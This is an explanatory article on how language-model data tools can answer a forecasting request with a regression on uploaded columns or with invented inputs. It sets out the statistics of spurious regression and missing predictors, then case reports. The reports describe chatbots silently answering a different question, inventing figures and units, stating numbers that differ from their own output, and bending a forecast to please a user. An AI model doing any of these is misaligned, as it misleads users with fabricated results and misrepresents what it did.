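# Language models that replace a forecasting task with a regression on supplied variables or with invented inputs

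## What a forecasting request asks for, and how a model can answer a different one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, in reply to written requests. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and several can now answer questions about a spreadsheet. Users sometimes ask them for a forecast, which is an estimate of a value that nobody can observe yet. Instead of making one, the model may work out how the spreadsheet's columns relate to one another, or fill in figures it lacks, and call the result a forecast. Task substitution means doing a different, usually easier, task than the one the user requested and presenting the result as the answer. The task the model does instead is called the proxy task.

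Suppose the sales manager of a furniture company has a file with twelve rows, one for each quarter from 2023 through 2025. Its columns hold sales, advertising spending, staff numbers and website visits. On the last day of 2025, the manager uploads the file to a chatbot and asks, "What will our sales be next year?"

### What an answer needs

A forecast needs a target, meaning the quantity to predict, and the word "sales" doesn't fully specify one. It could mean revenue or pieces of furniture, for the whole company or one shop. OTexts' *Determining what to forecast*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, puts such choices (each product line or groups of them, each outlet or the total, weekly or annual figures) before any search for data. "Next year" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the calendar year or the company's financial year, as one total or as four quarters. The kind of number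 needed depends on the decision the forecast will inform. *The forecasting workflow*, a chapter of another online textbook, recommends an expected value for staff planning and, for restocking, a quantile, which is a level that demand will stay below with a chosen probability.

A request's specification is what it states about the target, the date, the permitted data and what counts as an answer. The manager's specification is seven words long, and a human forecaster would ask about what it leaves out. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task* describes defining the problem as often the most difficult part of forecasting.

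A forecast can also use only the information available on the day it is made. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as predicting the future "as accurately as possible, given all of the information available", which includes past data and known future events. If the company has already fixed its advertising budget for 2026, the forecast can use that budget, but it can't use the number of website visits in 2026, which nobody knows yet. Researchers call the use of predictors (variables used to predict another variable) that were unavailable at the time "feature leakage", and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that it confuses a model's skill with its access to information.

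A forecast also needs some reason to expect the past pattern to last. *Forecasting data and methods* lists this as one of two conditions for any numerical forecast, along with the existence of figures about the past. A company that sold more every autumn for three years has some reason to expect the same again, but much less reason if it closed half its shops in December. A statistical association in past data that gives no reason to expect the same association later is a spurious relationship.

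The last part of a forecast is a statement of uncertainty, such as a range with a probability attached. A forecaster can judge how wide the range should be from an out-of-sample test, which uses outcomes that neither the fitted formula nor the language model could have seen. The minimum standard in such a test is the naive forecast that the next value will equal the latest one.

The manager's file could support a modest answer of this kind. Exponential smoothing is a common method that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. *Know your time series* sets a minimum of nine quarterly values for the version that includes a seasonal pattern, and the file has twelve. The method needs only the sales column, not the other three.

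### From the file to the reply

The commercial tools work in much the same way. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes a model that writes Python code and runs it in a notebook, an environment that keeps earlier results for later steps. Mistral AI's *Analyze data* describes a similar routine for the chatbot Le Chat, and Anthropic's *Introducing the analysis tool in Claude.ai* describes one for Claude. A language model that uses tools like these over several steps, for example to run code or open files, is called an agent.

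With the manager's file, the agent would typically load the table, print the column names and a few rows, and then work out what the columns mean. Mistral AI advises clear headers because the model relies on them to understand the data. A header such as "adv" does not show whether the figures are in dollars or thousands of dollars, or whether the money was budgeted or spent, so the model has to guess. Evkaya and de Carvalho (2024), in *Using ChatGPT for Data Science Analyses*, saw an earlier version of ChatGPT guess sensible units for a house-price file that stated none, but a bad guess raises no error.

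Next the model turns the question into a procedure, a step that developers have given little attention. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) maps 45 systems onto six stages of an analyst's work and finds that most concentrate on exploring, charting and modelling data and neglect "business understanding", the stage at which an analyst works out what the problem is. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's first choice of method may not match the user's intent. At this step, the manager's question "what will our sales be" can become "what explains our sales", which the model can answer with short code that runs without trouble.

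Python stops with an error message if, for example, the code names a column that does not exist, but it does not check whether the code answers the manager's question. The software may expose the problem only when the code tries to calculate a figure for 2026, because a formula that includes advertising needs an advertising figure for that year and the file ends in 2025. OpenAI's Python environment cannot fetch anything from the web, so the missing number has to come from the user's files, a connected source, a calculation or the model itself. If the model types four plausible numbers into the code, the run finishes normally.

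The model then describes the output in prose, and the description can differ from the calculation. Evkaya and de Carvalho found that ChatGPT reported a correlation of 0.74 when its own chart showed 0.68. A wrong label can mislead more than a wrong number. Statistical software commonly calls any value a formula returns "predicted", including values for past quarters. If the model repeats that word under a chart, the manager can't tell from the reply that the line stops in 2025.

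A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result with no sign that anything went wrong. Such failures are common in data analysis generally. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited an agent called DS-STAR on 1,054 tasks from three standard test sets. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (38% of all tasks) delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting failure. The researchers sorted these errors into five categories, including fabricated or unsupported data.

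*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, 2026) comes closer to measuring task substitution. The researchers gave 236 requests about finance, staffing and public safety to an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. In 153 cases, the agent wrote a database query that ran successfully but measured something other than what the request described. For example, when asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, it ranked them by total deaths. When asked about a "sustained negative balance", it looked for any single balance below zero, without checking whether the balance stayed negative over time. The researchers judged the matches themselves, and many of the requests depend on words like "unusually" or "severe", so a more lenient reader would count fewer failures. Neither study isolates forecasting requests, and we know of no published rate for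 them.

### The two substitutions

Regression means fitting a formula that gives the target from the predictors with the smallest error on past data. Suppose the model fits the furniture company's sales to its advertising, both in thousands of dollars a quarter, and gets:

sales = 400 + 5 × advertising

According to the reply, advertising is the main driver of sales, and each extra dollar of it goes with five dollars of revenue. This may accurately describe the data from 2023 to 2025, though a regression can't show that advertising drives sales. But the reply contains no figure for 2026. If the model gives it as the answer to the manager's question, the model has fitted a relationship among the supplied columns instead of making a forecast.

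A model can use regression and still answer the forecasting request. *Causal models and predictors* works through nearly the same case, using realistic monthly data to regress sales on advertising. Over twelve held-back months, the regression missed by 1,954 on average, while exponential smoothing on the sales history alone missed by 4,810. But the formula needs the advertising figure for the month being forecast. The previous month's figure would not have helped, since its correlation with sales was 0.00. A firm that knows its advertising only one month ahead can therefore use the formula to forecast sales only one month ahead.

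The furniture company would need its advertising budget for the whole of 2026 to get a forecast from the formula that the manager can test and use. Without the budget, the formula gives at most a conditional forecast, which holds only if the predictors take stated future values.

In the other substitution, the model fills that gap by writing 100, 105, 110 and 115 into the code as the advertising figures for 2026. The formula returns 900, 925, 950 and 975, and the reply gives next year's sales as $3.75 million. If the model had written 80 for every quarter, the forecast would have been $3.2 million. No file or message contains either set of figures. Each figure is an invented input, meaning a value that the model made up and used as if someone had supplied, measured or justified it.

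A fitted formula needs future values of its predictors to produce a forecast, so a model that runs a regression can easily go on to invent them. The two substitutions can also occur separately. A model can report a regression and stop there, or it can make up a growth rate of 8% and apply it to last year's total without a regression. Neither result can serve as a forecast, because the regression still lacks its predictors' future values, however closely it fits the past, and the made-up growth rate carries no information about the company.

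### Invention, assumption, simulation and error

Forecasters also make up values, but they say that they are doing so. *Forecasting with regression* gives the example of a policy maker who wants to compare two futures for US consumer spending. In one, income grows by 1% and savings by 0.5% in each of four quarters; in the other, both fall by the same amounts. These numbers are invented, but nobody could mistake them for measurements because the exercise presents them as scenarios. A chatbot would be doing the same thing if it told a manager, "If you spend $100,000 a quarter on advertising, the formula gives sales of $3.6 million."

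A simulation makes up a whole dataset. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes simulated data as resting entirely on background knowledge and assumptions about the truth, so that their fidelity depends on how good those assumptions are. *A simple example* teaches forecasting with fifty weeks of demand figures and tells the reader that they are simulated. The same figures would be a fabrication if they were presented as "our demand, 2025" without that disclosure.

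Some cases are undisclosed. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on agents for the Earth sciences, lists failures that include random numbers substituted for a model's output and invented lookup tables falsely attributed to real datasets. The developers responded by banning synthetic substitutes, so a tool that cannot reach its source must now return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, uses the term "data fabrication" for output files that meet the required format but contain values the agent never computed.

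An invented input differs from an ordinary factual error. If the model reads 105 in the file and reports 150, checking the file corrects the mistake. An invented input has no such source to check, though it can still be accurate. One Earth-science agent in *From FAIR to AWARE* put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast. The distance was roughly right, but it was not in the supplied data, and the output did not distinguish it from the numbers that were.

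A reader can usefully ask where a number in a reply came from and whether the reply makes that clear. For example, the reader could ask this about an advertising figure of 100 for the first quarter of 2026.

| Origin of the 100 | What the manager sees | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The figure stands in a 2026 budget that the manager uploaded | A genuine input |
| Derived | The reply gives it as the average of the last four quarters in the file | An estimate that the manager can check |
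| Assumed openly | The reply begins "if you spend 100" | An assumption behind a conditional forecast |
| Passed off as real | The reply mentions "planned advertising of 100", or gives only the sales total | An invented input |

Some cases don't fit a single row. A model may write "assumed values" as a comment in its code and leave the assumption out of its reply. OpenAI tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions. A programmer who did so would find the comment, but the manager, who reads only the reply, would still take the figure as real. The model may also derive the 100 by a sensible calculation and never mention it. The value is then not invented, but the manager isn't told that the forecast depends on it.

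Vague requests are harder to classify. *ConDABench* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an "efficiency ratio". The model assumes output divided by input, while the user had a different formula in mind, so the model confidently answers the wrong question. The same happens if the manager meant the financial year and the model chose the calendar year. Asking the user would have prevented the mistake, but the model did attempt a task that the words could describe. In contrast, a correlation from 2023 to 2025 does not answer "What will our sales be next year?" under any reading. A model has clearly substituted the task only if the request, however short, rules out the proxy task.

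## Statistical theory: why the substitutes do not forecast

The furniture company's formula, sales = 400 + 5 × advertising, can fail as a forecast in two ways. The relationship may be a coincidence in the 2023 to 2025 data. Even if it is real, the formula can't forecast 2026 sales without a 2026 advertising figure. Statisticians analyzed both problems long before language models existed. Their results apply to any person or program that runs such a regression, so we can use them to judge how reliable a substituted answer is, but not to estimate how often models give one.

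### Unrelated series that drift

Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), the statistician Udny Yule put the correlation between them at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Yule thought the correlation was sheer nonsense, though he imagined an enthusiast arguing that scientific thinking had drawn people away from the Church while scientific progress had lowered the death rate.

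The usual significance test overstates the evidence for the correlation of 0.95. With 46 unrelated observations, a correlation typically falls within about 0.15 of zero, so the test puts the odds against getting 0.95 by chance at many millions to one. But the test assumes that each year's value is independent of the year before. The marriage share declined slowly for years at a stretch, so the 46 years contain far fewer than 46 separate pieces of evidence. Two lines that each slope one way for most of a period will correlate strongly, positively if they slope the same way and negatively if they don't.

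Yule checked this with unrelated artificial series, some made by drawing numbered cardboard discs from a bag. For each type of series, he calculated 600 correlations from samples of ten observations. In samples of this size, a correlation beyond about 0.63 is significant at the 5% level under the usual test, meaning that unrelated, independent data would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time.

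| How each series moves | Correlations beyond ±0.6 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Each value is independent of the last | 6% | under 1% |
| Each value is the last one plus an independent random step | 32% | 3% |
| The steps themselves tend to keep going in the same direction | 78% | 37% |

The series in the middle row is a random walk. It has no built-in trend, but each step permanently shifts the total, so any stretch of the series usually ends well above or below where it started. Yule was not very worried about random walks. He used the word "nonsense" only for the bottom row, where strong correlations are the most common result.

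Regressing unrelated random walks on each other produces false relationships much more often when the series are longer. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. At the 5% level, about five of the 100 pairs should have shown a significant relationship, but 76 did. When they used five unrelated walks as predictors instead of one, the figure was 96. In a separate run of 100 pairs, the test statistic averaged 4.5 when it should have averaged about 0.8, and they estimated that the cut-off for significance would have to rise from 2 to 11.2. The margin of error on the 76 is only about eight points either way, even though 100 pairs is a small simulation by today's standards.

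Many economic series behave roughly like this. Oil prices and bond yields, the subject of one reported chatbot case, are two familiar examples.

More data does not solve the problem. Phillips proved in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* that the test statistic for two independent random walks grows without limit as the series get longer. A walk of 2,000 steps looks just like a walk of 50 when both are plotted at the same size. The correlation between two long walks is therefore as erratic as the correlation between two short ones, but the test gives a correlation from 2,000 observations much more weight than the same correlation from 50.

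Rank correlations, which use only the order of the values and are a common choice for awkward data, also mislead when applied to random walks. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that the standard tests for the two best-known ones, Spearman's and Kendall's, reject independence almost every time when the walks are long enough. At 2,000 observations, a Spearman correlation beyond 0.044 in either direction counts as significant, but correlations between unrelated walks have a standard deviation of about 0.47. Shuffling one column many times to see what chance alone would produce fails too, because the shuffled column no longer drifts. The observed correlation has to be compared with correlations between unrelated random walks.

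The series need not wander off for good, either. Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found similar false results, at any sample size, for series that always return to their average but do so slowly. Granger and Newbold had already given a formula for this case. Suppose that two unrelated series of length T each carry over a fraction φ of their last deviation from average. The variance of the correlation between them is then roughly

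(1/T) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

With 20 observations and φ = 0.9, the variance of the correlation is about 0.47, against 0.05 when values are independent over time. With twelve quarters, as in the furniture company's file, the correlations can't cluster around zero in a single peak if φ is above about 0.77. Twelve quarters are also far too few to estimate φ well, so the manager couldn't rule out a value that high from the file.

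### Levels, changes and R-squared

All these failures come from regressing levels on levels. A level is the value itself, such as sales of $900,000 this quarter, and a change is the difference from the previous quarter. In a random walk the changes are independent, as the usual test assumes. When Granger and Newbold ran their regressions on the changes in the same kind of walks, the test showed a relationship in 2 to 10 of every 100 runs, depending on the number of predictors, compared with 76 to 96 when they used levels.

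They also cite a real case from David Sheppard's 1971 book on British finance. A regression of UK consumption on the money stock and one category of spending, for 1947 to 1962, had an R-squared of 0.99 in levels. R-squared is the share of the target's past variation that the formula reproduces, and the version they quote includes a penalty for extra predictors, so it can fall below zero. When the regression used changes instead of levels, R-squared was −0.03. The levels regression had captured the postwar rise in all three series but explained almost none of the variation in consumption growth from year to year.

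A forecaster needs to know how sales will change, because on the last day of 2025 the furniture company already knows their current level. The naive forecast repeats that level, and on a smoothly drifting series it would also earn a high R-squared. A formula can therefore reproduce past levels almost perfectly and still add nothing to the naive forecast.

That is why a reply that says "the model explains 96% of the variation" should not reassure anyone. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* regresses the number of air passengers in Australia on rice production in Guinea over 42 years and gets an R-squared of 0.958. The textbook adds that such a regression might appear to give reasonable short-term forecasts, but generally won't keep working. It can appear to work because Guinea's rice harvest rose fairly steadily, so rice production stands in for the year. The year itself would serve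 the same purpose, and its future values are already known. Once either trend changes, the rice regression is no longer useful for forecasting.

The formula's errors on past data are a better guide than R-squared. If they come in long runs, several years too high and then several too low, the formula has missed whatever moves the series over time. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this persistence, and is near 2 when each error is unrelated to the one before and near 0 when errors persist. Granger and Newbold saw a published equation with an R-squared of 0.99 and a Durbin–Watson value of 0.093. Their rule was that strongly persistent errors mean the equation is wrong, whatever its R-squared.

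They did not consider taking changes a complete cure, and suggested fitting the regression on both levels and changes and comparing the results. Taking changes may also leave some shared patterns in place. *Time Series Regression with Trends*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of ice cream sales and harmful algal blooms, which both rise in warm weather. A busy autumn could link furniture sales and website visits in the same way, and the link would remain in quarterly changes. A forecaster can put the season in the formula directly, since the calendar for 2026 is already known.

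### Drifting series that stay together

Some drifting series do have a lasting relationship. The wholesale and retail prices of coffee may each wander a long way over twenty years, but the gap between them keeps returning to its usual size, because shops can't sell below cost for long and competition stops them from charging far above it. Statisticians call two series cointegrated when each one wanders but some fixed combination of them, such as y − 2x, keeps returning to a stable level.

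Cointegration gives a forecaster a reason to expect an association to continue, which a spurious relationship does not. It also allows a forecast from prices already known, with no future inputs. If the gap between the two prices is now 10 cents above normal, and the retail price has usually closed three-tenths of the excess each month, the forecast is that the retail price will fall about 3 cents next month. A regression on changes alone would omit the size of the gap.

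A high correlation between levels doesn't distinguish the two situations, since unrelated random walks can produce one too. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, proposes distinguishing the sample correlation from the correlation in the process that generated the data. The practical test checks whether the gap keeps returning to a stable level. It has to be stricter than usual because least squares has already picked the combination that makes the gap look as steady as possible.

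Even a lasting relation between sales and advertising may not help forecast sales. Suppose the furniture company sets each year's advertising at a fixed share of revenue. Sales and advertising will then stay together for as long as the policy lasts, but when a gap opens, advertising adjusts to close it. The gap therefore helps predict the advertising budget but is of little use for predicting sales. The manager would know about such a policy, but a language model given only the spreadsheet would not have that information.

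### Searching many columns

A spreadsheet usually has more than one candidate predictor, and an agent can try them all in seconds. Suppose that 20 columns have no relation to sales, that no column drifts, and that the tests are independent. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false find is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. On average, one of the 20 columns will look significant. If the reply mentions only that column, the user sees one impressive result and has no idea that there were 19 failures.

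Real columns are often correlated (website visits and website orders, for example), which usually lowers the 64% somewhat. But trying each column in several ways raises it. An agent can lag the column by one or two quarters, take logarithms, or drop a year that doesn't fit.

A standard correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive drops back to about 5%. This works only if each test is sound, and tests on drifting levels aren't. The furniture file has three columns besides sales. With sound, independent tests at the 5% level, three unrelated predictors would give at least one false positive 14% of the time. In Granger and Newbold's simulation with three unrelated random walks as predictors, a single joint test of all three gave a false positive 93% of the time.

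The other remedy is to judge the chosen formula on data that were not used to choose it. MathWorks' *Time Series Regression VII*, a tutorial on forecasting, warns that it is misleading to draw conclusions about a model's parts from the same data used to build it. The formula's overall predictive power can still be tested on held-back periods. With twelve quarters, there is little to hold back. A manager who keeps the four quarters of 2025 for the test has eight left for choosing among the columns and fitting the formula.

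### A formula with a missing input

Now suppose the relationship is real and will last. The formula is still

y = a + bx

and it needs next year's x, which the file lacks, to give next year's y. *Forecasting with regression* separates two kinds of calculation here. An ex-ante forecast uses only what is known when the forecaster makes it. An ex-post forecast fills in the values that x later turned out to have, which makes it useful for studying the formula but not a genuine forecast. A language model at the end of 2025 can't produce the ex-post kind for 2026, so the x has to come from somewhere else.

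One tempting way to get it is to draw x at random from its own past, perhaps thousands of times, and call the result a simulation. It looks reasonable because every value drawn really occurred. The trouble is that a least-squares line always passes through the point where both variables are at their averages. If the past average of x is x̄ and that of y is ȳ, then

ȳ = a + bx̄

Random draws of x average x̄, so the forecasts average ȳ, the past average of the target. This is true whatever the formula and however strong the relationship.

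Suppose a target rises by 1 every quarter over 41 quarters, from 80 to 120, so that its average is 100. Suppose also that the fitted line is y = 50 + 2x, and that x has averaged 25 with a standard deviation of 5. Random draws of x then give forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 × 5 = 10, centred on 50 + 2 × 25 = 100, a level the target last had five years ago. The naive forecast for the next quarter is 120, and continuing the trend gives 121.

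Adding the formula's past errors to each draw, because real outcomes never fall exactly on the line, doesn't help. The variance of y over the 41 quarters is 140, of which the line accounts for 100 (the square of 10) and the errors for the other 40. Adding the errors back gives a variance of 140 again, or a standard deviation of about 11.8. The simulation therefore reproduces the average and spread of past sales but loses the order of the quarters, which was all the forecaster needed in this example.

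The result can look very precise. The average of 10,000 draws would fall within about 0.2 of 100, and their histogram would be smooth. The draws centre on 100 whether the forecast is for next quarter or for ten years from now.

Fixing x at its average of 25 is no better. *Forecasting with regression* gives the textbook formula for a 95% prediction interval, which treats x as known. With x at 25, the interval runs from roughly 87 to 113 and excludes both the naive forecast and the trend. It accounts for the regression's errors but not for the possibility that the value of x was invented.

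The past average is sometimes the right input, though. *Forecasting with regression* uses income growth to predict US consumption growth, both measured as quarterly percentage changes. If income grows by its historical average of 0.72%, consumption should grow by about 0.75%, with a 95% interval from −0.45% to 1.94%. Growth rates tend to return to their average, so the average is a sensible default input. Random draws would also be sensible if y and x had fluctuated around fixed averages, with each quarter independent of the last, because the past average would then be a good forecast and the past spread a good measure of uncertainty.

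The analyst can use random draws even for the rising series by drawing past changes in y, instead of past levels of x, and adding each one to the latest value of y. Every past change was 1, so every draw gives 121.

### Sound ways to fill the gap

Forecasters have several good ways to deal with a missing predictor.

The simplest approach is to use a predictor whose value is already known. To forecast sales four quarters ahead, the forecaster regresses sales on advertising from four quarters earlier, then enters this quarter's advertising into the fitted equation. MathWorks does this with a one-year delay, forecasting a default rate for 2006 from four risk measures for 2005. A delay reduces the number of usable pairs, and a delay of four quarters leaves the furniture company with eight. The relationship may also be much weaker across a year than within a quarter.

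Forecasts of some predictors are already available. *Forecasting with regression* mentions projections from government agencies, and an electricity example in *Forecasting*, another textbook section, notes that a weather bureau could supply temperature forecasts for the next 14 days. Otherwise, the analyst can forecast the predictors. MathWorks does this with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. The number of coefficients grows quickly as variables and past periods are added. Four predictors and three past periods require 52 coefficients, far too many to estimate from a short file.

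Forecasting the predictor first may still give a worse result than forecasting the target without it. In the example of the rising target, a straight line fitted to x would rise by about 0.36 a quarter and reach 32.5 next quarter. The formula then gives 50 + 2 × 32.5 = 115, which is much better than 100 but worse than the 120 or 121 available without x. *Forecasting with regression* notes that, in general, predictors can be harder to forecast than the target.

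A scenario, by contrast, uses assumed inputs that need not be accurate. For illustration, the electricity example explicitly sets the temperature at 26 degrees for all 14 days, though it could have used the weather bureau's figures. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* explains that any single scenario may have a low probability. Best, middle and worst cases can show a manager the range of possible results, but the middle case is not necessarily a forecast. A scenario's prediction interval also leaves out uncertainty about the predictors, so it is too narrow if read as an ordinary forecast interval.

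Monte Carlo simulation restores that uncertainty. The analyst gives each unknown input a probability distribution, draws from it many times, and reports the spread of the results. The code can be nearly identical to the code for the random draws above, but a forecast needs a distribution for x next quarter, given everything known today, rather than for x at some unspecified time in the past ten years. For the furniture company, a justified distribution might centre on the approved advertising budget and take its width from how far actual spending has differed from earlier budgets. If the company has no budget yet, someone has to ask the manager, who may be able to give a range.

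A reply must therefore disclose any number it makes up and also have a reason to expect that number at the date in question. A reply that admits to drawing next year's advertising from the past three years is honest, and the manager can see what is wrong with it, but the admission does not improve the forecast.

An out-of-sample test can reveal a bad input even when nobody spots the flaw in the reasoning, provided that the test obtains x in the same way as the real forecast will. Supplying the true past values of x tests only the formula. MathWorks recommends comparing the formula's errors with those of the naive forecast, which holds the last value constant. This comparison is easy to get wrong. In MathWorks's own example, the code is meant to measure how far the last value was from the actual outcomes, but it subtracts the last value from the formula's predictions instead. The code runs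 without an error message and prints 0.2945 as the baseline's error, although that number is the typical distance between the two forecasts.

In the test on the rising series, an analyst goes back one quarter, to when the target stood at 119, and draws x at random from the 40 quarters then available. The resulting forecasts are centred on 99.5, which is 20.5 below the outcome of 120. The naive forecast of 119 missed by 1.

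## Case reports: transcripts of forecasting and data analysis

Theory explains why a regression on drifting series makes a poor forecast, but we need transcripts of conversations to find out whether chatbots give users such forecasts. Few published transcripts involve forecasting. One that comes close starts with two drifting series, the price of oil and the interest rate on US government bonds.

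### Oil prices and bond yields

On April 7, 1986, the brokerage Merrill Lynch published an investment newsletter whose cover charted the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds and the price of a barrel of West Texas crude. The two had moved together since 1973, with a correlation of 0.9, and the newsletter suggested that cheaper oil might bring lower long-term interest rates. In April 2025 Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, gave ChatGPT the data behind the chart. He describes the test in *Machine Learning Algos Often Fail*, an article on Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence. He asked ChatGPT to analyze the two variables and added, "Can either of these variables be used to predict the other?"

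ChatGPT began with a long account of events that moved oil prices and interest rates in those years, most of it irrelevant in Smith's view. It then cited one published study which found that long-term bond yields help explain oil returns (percentage changes in the oil price), and another which found that the expected volatility of the 10-year yield helps predict the returns and volatility of oil. ChatGPT concluded that bond yields can predict oil prices, that the reverse is "less evident", and that causality runs mainly from yields to oil.

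Smith finds two mistakes in this. First, the studies dealt with returns, while ChatGPT's conclusion was about the level of the oil price. A study of returns might find that oil tends to gain 1% in the month after yields rise, but that doesn't tell anyone which oil price goes with a yield of 4%. Merrill Lynch's analysts had also confused levels with changes. Interest rates tend to rise with inflation, which is the rate at which prices change, but the chart showed the price of oil itself. If oil rose to $40 and stayed there, it would stop adding to inflation and interest rates could come back down, whereas the chart implied that they would stay at 14%.

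Smith's second objection is that ChatGPT reversed the direction of causation. This matters less for a forecast, because one variable can predict another without causing it. In Mind Matters' *Illusions* (2025), Smith himself gives the example of a student's scores on two tests, which predict each other because both depend on how well the student knows the material.

The old relationship failed badly after 1986. When oil rose above $130 in 2008, the relationship implied a 10-year yield above 30%, but the actual yield was 4%. When the yield fell to 0.62% in 2020, it implied an oil price of −$26, but the actual price was $41. Both inputs were far outside the range of the original data, where any fitted line is least reliable. The relationship also failed at an ordinary oil price, since the chart put interest rates at about 14% when oil cost $40, far above the 2020 yield at nearly the same price.

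Smith, not ChatGPT, calculated these figures by extending the 1973–1986 relationship. For 2008, he inferred yields from oil, the direction that ChatGPT had called less evident. Smith had asked ChatGPT about the relationship between the two columns, not for a value on any future date, so ChatGPT did not replace a forecast with that relationship. His article does not give the model version. In his account, ChatGPT cites studies and does not run a regression or invent an input.

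The reply may contain a different substitution, though. Smith asked ChatGPT to analyze his data, but the conclusion he quotes rests on other people's studies of other data. ChatGPT seems to have answered the easier question of whether researchers have linked bond yields to oil, instead of whether these two series can predict each other. However, Smith quotes only part of the reply, and the rest may have included some calculation.

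### Forecasts from uploaded files

A well-documented case of a substituted forecast would include the prompt, model, date, code and output. We know of no published transcript that includes all five and shows a chatbot answering a forecasting request with a regression on the uploaded columns or with random future inputs. The closest reports are weaker evidence, and none shows either substitution in a forecast.

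Of these case reports, only Daily Build's *Tesla stock price in 2026* contains a real forecasting request. The newsletter is undated but probably from 2023, since its three-year forecast ends in August 2026. The writer uploaded five years of Tesla share prices to Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's tool for running Python code, and asked for a prediction of the next five years. The model chose ARIMA, a standard method that predicts a series from its own past values and errors, and drew a flat line. The writer answered, "It's just a flat line, I need real predictions here! Do it again!" The model then switched to a form of exponential smoothing that can extend a trend. The writer shortened the forecast period to between one and three years, and the new line rose all the way to August 2026.

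Both lines are forecasts, because they use the target's past prices and need no future values of anything else. The flat line was probably the better one, since share prices behave much like random walks, for which the naive forecast is hard to beat. But the writer took it for a failure and called the rising line "beautiful". The newsletter reports no test of either method on past prices, so the only recorded reason for the switch is that the user disliked the first answer. It also omits the code and the predicted prices. The user's request for "real predictions" helped push the model from a defensible forecast to a less defensible one.

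*Anyone successfully using Code Interpreter via API for real analysis?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum from about March 2025, describes something closer to invented inputs. A developer was using GPT-4o to answer simple questions about staff data, such as the lowest and highest salaries. Sometimes the model loaded the file and started work, then replaced the data with "a hardcoded example list" and answered from that. Another participant pointed out that the developer had stored the files in a search tool instead of the Python environment, and the developer agreed that this explained the inconsistency. Without the code or the model's replies, we can't tell whether the model mentioned the switch.

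Another thread, *Code Interpreter hallucinating?*, contains similar complaints. One user asked about the same long file three times, and the tool described it as a list of people with their ages and professions, then as weather information, then as scores from a game. The file contained none of these. Another user found that the Python code was fine but the explanation changed the wording of a tweet in the data. None of these users wanted a forecast, but a made-up sales history would ruin a forecast as surely as a made-up advertising budget, and the user would have less reason to suspect it.

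### Three business datasets

Ordinary data questions are much better documented. In September 2026, Nate Rosidi, who teaches analytics, gave ChatGPT three small files and published the calculations in KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*. He used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra for a fast first pass and GPT-5.6 Luna for separate runs without time pressure. He didn't ask for any forecasts, but one of his questions was about a trend, and many forecasts are made by extending a trend.

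The file for that question lists 40 orders placed between January 1 and 21, 2024. Rosidi asked whether shipping was getting faster or slower, and Terra answered that it was getting faster.

| Week of order | Average days from dispatch to delivery | Orders not yet delivered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.17 | 3 of 15 |
| Second | 2.29 | 8 of 15 |
| Third | 1.00 | 7 of 10 |

The averages are correct, but the file ends on January 21, so an order from the third week could have a delivery date only if it arrived within a few days. The calculation skipped the slower orders because their delivery dates were still blank. A forecast based on a straight line through these averages would give a delivery time of about zero days in week four and a negative one in week five.

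Rosidi calls Terra's conclusion backwards, which is slightly overstated because the file doesn't show that shipping was slowing down either. Luna's answer, based on the same file, began with a warning that the improvement was an illusion.

Rosidi also asked for the average delivery time. Terra subtracted the dispatch date from the delivery date and reported 2.6 days. Rosidi wanted the time from order to delivery, which averages 6.09 days. This looks more like a vague specification than a substituted task, because "average delivery time" can reasonably mean either, though Rosidi insists that the question has only one answer. Terra's real fault was not saying that it had counted from dispatch. Rosidi's own figure is also flawed because it leaves out the 18 orders that had not arrived. Three of those were placed in the first week, so the customers had already waited at least 14 days.

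Other numbers in the replies did not come from any calculation. Terra wrote in a note that only 22 of 50 orders had delivery dates and that 28 were still pending. The file has 40 orders, 18 of them pending. Checking the subtraction would not have revealed the error, because 50 minus 22 is 28.

For a second file, on regional sales, the model reported total sales of $3.68 million for the Asia-Pacific region. The column adds up to 3,675.49, with no currency or unit. The model wrote code but did not run it, and it apparently assumed the figures were in thousands of dollars. The unit is an invented input, and it would carry over into any forecast made from the column.

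Running the code didn't prevent this sort of error. Luna ran its queries on the sales file and still wrote that Asia-Pacific was more than 60% ahead of two US regions combined, when the true gap was 2.8%. In the same paragraph, it correctly put Asia-Pacific 32% ahead of northern Europe. Rosidi advises checking that every number in the prose also appears in the code's output.

The third file covers Olympic athletes, and Rosidi asked whether height helps an athlete win a medal. Terra compared average heights of 176.5 cm for medallists and 176.2 cm for the rest, and concluded that height barely matters. Its answer omitted that 226 of the 352 rows have no height. The blanks weren't random, since 54% of athletes with a recorded height had won a medal, compared with 23% of those without one. Every run dropped the blank rows. Regression software commonly does the same, so a formula that predicts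 medals from height would have been fitted to the same 126 athletes.

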